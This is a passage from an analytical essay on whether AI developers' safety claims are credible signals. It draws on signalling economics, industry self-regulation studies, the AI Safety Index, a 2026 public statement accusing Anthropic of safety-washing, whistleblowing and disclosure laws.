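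*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) models workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own, without employers being able to tell the difference. Employers can still learn who is able. But less able workers now submit more, so the most able have to submit even more to stay ahead. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able work harder than they did before it existed. If workers can also sell their own output elsewhere, and AI is abundant, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they work, and they tend to invest too little in their skills.

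The example of the two developers can illustrate the first of these outcomes. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a convincing safety document from 10 to 5 for the careful developer and from 50 to 10 for the careless one. One document no longer separates them, but four would, because four cost the careless developer 40, which is all it could gain. The careful developer now spends 20 on documents, twice as much as before, and loses 5 on every sale, while its customers have four times as much to read.

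*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds a second kind of evidence, such as a supervised work trial, which AI can do less to fake. In the model, AI saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, so a slightly better cover letter proves nothing. If standing out would take a much better letter, strong applicants may send the same one as everybody else, but only when they have used up all the supervised evidence available. Otherwise, a little more of that evidence would set them apart.

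An outside evaluator's visit is the closest thing AI developers have to a supervised trial, but qualified evaluators are few. Vaccari's model suggests that adding evaluators would reduce imitation more than adding paperwork. He also finds that adding verification capacity can backfire, because the monopolist selling AI assistance may respond by serving weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. That risk seems smaller here, since the large developers build their own AI and don't need to buy assistance.

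Some field evidence suggests that employers adapt when a signal weakens. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a study of an online job platform, where the link between cover letter quality and callbacks fell by half after an AI writing tool arrived, and employers put more weight on work histories. The accounting body ACCA has moved its session exams to test centers where it can, because of concerns about remote exams. A signal can thus lose its value without ruining the market, if the people relying on it notice and switch to another. AI customers are less likely to notice than employers, who eventually see how their staff perform.

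### Rewarding the part that can be measured

A signal can also harm safety even when nobody fakes anything. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed workers who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Rewarding the measured task draws effort away from the others. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may neglect to encourage curiosity or teach clear expression. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better to reward the measured task weakly or not at all, even if it can measure that task perfectly.

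Suppose a developer has 100 safety staff and assigns *m* of them to work that improves published test scores and *u* to unobservable work such as monitoring and security. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, and total safety is √*m* + √*u*. A developer that cared only about safety would split the team evenly, for a total of 14.1. If customers start rewarding test scores, so that the developer maximizes 2√*m* + √*u*, it moves staff until 80 work on the tests and 20 on unobservable work. The test result, √*m*, rises by 26%, while total safety falls by 5%, to 13.4.

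Total safety can rise if the reward also pays for a bigger team. With the same lopsided split, it exceeds its starting level once the developer has hired more than 11 extra people. Rewarding test scores therefore does harm when it only moves staff around, but may do good when it brings in new money. It also helps if the two kinds of work support each other, as when a filter built to catch harmful requests from customers can also monitor the company's own agents.

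The newest public index of model safety measures only a small part of safety work. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, introduces a score that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. Some tests use common tricks for getting around refusals. Counting harmless requests was sensible, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

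But a large customer could measure refusals itself. The score doesn't cover who monitors the developer's internal agents or how well the developer guards its weights. Artificial Analysis calls the index a starting point and plans to cover more kinds of harm. If banks start choosing models by the current score, developers will have a reason to move staff from monitoring to refusals, which would raise their scores.

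### What happened in other industries

The best-known study of an industry's safety pledge is about American chemical companies. Their trade association started its Responsible Care program in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

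Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. No outsider checked the grades, and the association had never expelled a member for poor performance.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership was a sign of better environmental performance. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. A facility that emitted more than this counted as dirty for its sector.

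Members polluted more than comparable non-members. In the main analysis they also improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were more confident that the program had not made its members improve faster. Meanwhile, the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

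King and Lenox acknowledge weaknesses in the emissions data. Members may have reported more honestly than nonmembers and so looked dirtier by comparison, and the program also covered matters such as emergency planning, which emissions data don't measure. Still, a neighbor of a chemical plant who took membership as a sign that the plant was cleaner would have been misled on average.

The study gives less support to the idea that signals decay. King and Lenox looked for dirty firms rushing to join and clean ones leaving to protect their reputations, and found neither. Membership seems to have been a poor sign of clean production from the beginning, because a firm could be a member without doing much.

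Responsible Care later changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security program with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the program. So criticism can lead an industry to repair a weak signal, although a change in the rules doesn't prove that members polluted less.

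Outside checks may explain why OHSAS 18001, an international standard for protecting workers' health and safety, did better than Responsible Care. Both programs required companies to have certain procedures and did not set a maximum number of injuries, but OHSAS 18001 involved certification by outside bodies, which early Responsible Care did not.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US government injury data. The American workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The paper then matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones, compared how their records changed, and estimated that certification cut injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases serious enough to restrict someone's work or move them to another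 job by 24%.

A buyer who treated the certificate as evidence of a safer workplace was therefore right on average, even though companies usually hire their own certifiers, which creates the same conflict of interest that affects AI auditors. But employers have other reasons to prevent injuries. They lose the injured worker's labor and may pay compensation, and the worker knows about the injury. A developer with lax security for its model weights may lose nothing for years, and no government agency counts its security near-misses.

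The two studies measured different things in different industries, so they can't show that outside certification alone explains why their results differ. They do suggest that a list of procedures can be either a good or a bad signal. AI companies' safety frameworks are also mostly lists of procedures, and developers still do much of the evaluation themselves.

### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers on a wider range of practices than refusals. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using published material and companies' survey answers, with evidence up to June 3. Anthropic came first with a C+. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), it scored 2.66 on a scale where a C is worth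 2 and a B is worth 3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

These grades suggest that companies have not all learned to seem equally safe. The experts could still tell the leaders from the laggards, and the order changed over time. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

The grades for separate subjects are less reassuring. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which concerns preparations for AI that could escape human control. The institute's web page gives the highest grade for existential safety as C−. All nine companies did better at sharing information than at existential safety. This does not prove that any of them is safety-washing, because publishing a document is much easier than solving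 an unsolved problem. But a developer that wants a better overall grade will probably find it easier to publish more than to improve its existential safety.

Meta's progress illustrates the difficulty. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that the previous edition had given Meta some of the worst possible grades on existential safety. The institute now credits the company with a more detailed safety framework and with rewarding outsiders who find faults that could lead to catastrophe. The rewards are a change in Meta's behavior, but the new framework may mostly be a change in wording. Readers cannot tell from the grade how much each contributed.

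The institute also tells each company how to raise its grade "with relatively modest effort". Some of this advice would be hard for a careless developer to follow. For example, the institute asks OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Executives who intended to ignore the group would lose far more from this change than executives who meant to listen.

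The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. This is bad news for anyone who relied on the promises, but it doesn't quite match the drift predicted by the four steps, in which careless companies make ever grander claims. A company that withdraws a promise it would not have kept makes its image more accurate.

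The index does find that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from how their companies do business and what laws they support. That comes closer to safety-washing, although the finding rests mainly on public evidence, which shows little about the quality of safety work that outsiders cannot see.

### The November statement against Anthropic

Anthropic, the company at the top of the index, has faced the most prominent accusation of safety-washing. On November 18, 2026, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

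The signers seldom agree about AI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) says they include safety researchers, AI ethicists, supporters of open-source models and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The economist Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel prize with Holmström for work on contracts, signed. So did David Krueger, one of the seven experts behind the AI Safety Index, and the chair and the president of the Future of Life Institute.

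Signing the statement is consistent with ranking Anthropic first, because a C+ can be the best grade even when no developer is safe. Customers need the ranking to choose between suppliers, but deciding whether anyone should build such systems requires an absolute judgment of their safety.

The Center for AI Safety made three charges against Anthropic when it announced its statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). As Constantin summarizes them, the charges are that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

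The first charge describes an inconsistency that Anthropic has not hidden. The warning and the sales pitch are both public, so customers can judge whether they are consistent. The second charge is about a withdrawn promise. The statement says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public announcement in February.

The charge about lobbying would be the most telling if the details support it, since a developer that spent money on precautions should have less to fear from a law that forced its rivals to do the same. But such a developer might also oppose a badly drafted bill. The statement makes a different complaint, that Anthropic lobbied for regulation that served its own interests. A company could do both, but evidence that it did one would not show that it did the other.

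None of the three charges directly concerns the quality of Anthropic's monitoring or weight security, which few signers are in a position to know. Most of them also risk little by signing, and some have worked for competitors. Like a claim of safety, an accusation of safety-washing can be easy to make whether or not it is true.

Anthropic replies that its success serves a purpose. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. Two months earlier, in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, it said that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. The AI Safety Index broadly supports the claims about safeguards and openness when Anthropic is compared with other companies. Other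 companies also published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, which suggests that rivals do copy it, although they have also copied its retreat from pausing.

Critics disagree about which work a developer's safety image should match. Heidy Khlaaf, in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, accuses Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety" while concentrating on future catastrophes and neglecting ordinary harms from today's chatbots. The signers who worry about self-improving AI might want roughly the opposite. A developer can't satisfy both groups with the same evidence, and some accusations of safety-washing are disputes about what safety means.

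The statement had no visible effect on the offering, which Anthropic priced above its planned range the same day. Nolan reports that Anthropic's market value had fallen from about $1.76 trillion toward $1 trillion by November 28, but she does not connect the decline to the accusation.

Such campaigns risk punishing developers for claiming to be safe. The statement singles out Anthropic partly because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". A rival that makes no safety promises cannot be caught breaking them. Criticism makes safety claims more informative only when false claims draw more of it than true ones. If careful and careless developers are criticized alike for making safety claims, the careful ones may say less.

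### Employees who speak up

Outsiders may be unable to tell real safety work from imitation, but employees often can. Suppose 50 people at a careless developer know that it has switched off its monitors, and each has a 2% chance of telling outsiders in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. In the earlier example of reputation as a bond, a profit of 5.5 per sale would then be enough to keep a developer careful, well below the 15 that buyers would pay. If fear of retaliation cut each person's chance to 0.2%, the overall chance would drop below 10%, and the bond would fail because the profit needed would rise to about 37, more than buyers would pay.

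Formal channels for raising safety concerns help a company more than its customers, because managers can act on a report that outsiders normally never hear of. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a policy against retaliation and three main ways for staff to raise concerns, including an emergency system for harmful uses. A good written policy may also mean little. The AI Safety Index gives Meta reasonable marks for its whistleblowing policy but finds that Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company.

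Public resignations are harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, accused it of "gambling with our lives" and later joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters. He gave up a job at a company about to go public, which makes his alarm believable. But he objected to building such powerful AI in the present way, and people can share that objection without knowing of any secret failure. A company that hires people worried about AI will also see more of them leave in protest. Counting resignations would therefore penalize developers that recruit from the safety community, whereas a specific disclosure, such as the date someone switched off a monitor, could be checked.

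### Repeated scrutiny

A developer that fakes its safety work has to keep up the deception through repeated reviews. If each review has a 20% chance of exposing it, five reviews have a 67% chance of doing so. This assumes that each review brings new evidence, whereas five indexes based on the same system card would mostly repeat the same mistake.

Repeated reviews are more useful when reviewers keep old versions of a developer's documents and look for changes. The AI Safety Index identified the weakened promises within months, and its first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the change. Comparing documents takes little effort and requires no access to the company. But if a developer reduces the work behind its documents without changing them, someone has to inspect the company again from the inside to find out.

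### Disclosure laws in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a developer follows its own framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. This exception roughly separates honest error from safety-washing. The law also protects customers who have bought no shares and so cannot sue under securities law.

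However, California can fine a developer at most $1 million for each violation, an amount Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If a false claim brought in $40 million and had a 50% chance of being punished, only a fine above $80 million would deter it. Most of the deterrence would therefore have to come from bad publicity.

The European Union's AI Act carries much larger fines. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue, including for supplying misleading information. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $2 billion at its recent pace of sales. But much of the evidence goes to the Commission rather than the public, so customers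 have to trust that officials are reading it.

Both laws can make safety frameworks more informative by punishing lies, but they also give developers a reason to promise little. A company that must obey its own framework takes less legal risk by writing "we will consider appropriate measures" than "we will stop if the model passes this test". The AI Safety Index found that several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

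A regulator could prevent this by setting the thresholds itself. King and Lenox thought self-regulation worked better among American nuclear plants than among chemical companies because the nuclear industry's association could turn to a government agency with the power to shut a plant down. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills in the US Congress would similarly let the government block dangerous AI models, and would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced ones. None would override stricter state laws. As of December 4, Congress had passed none of the bills, and one was still a discussion draft.
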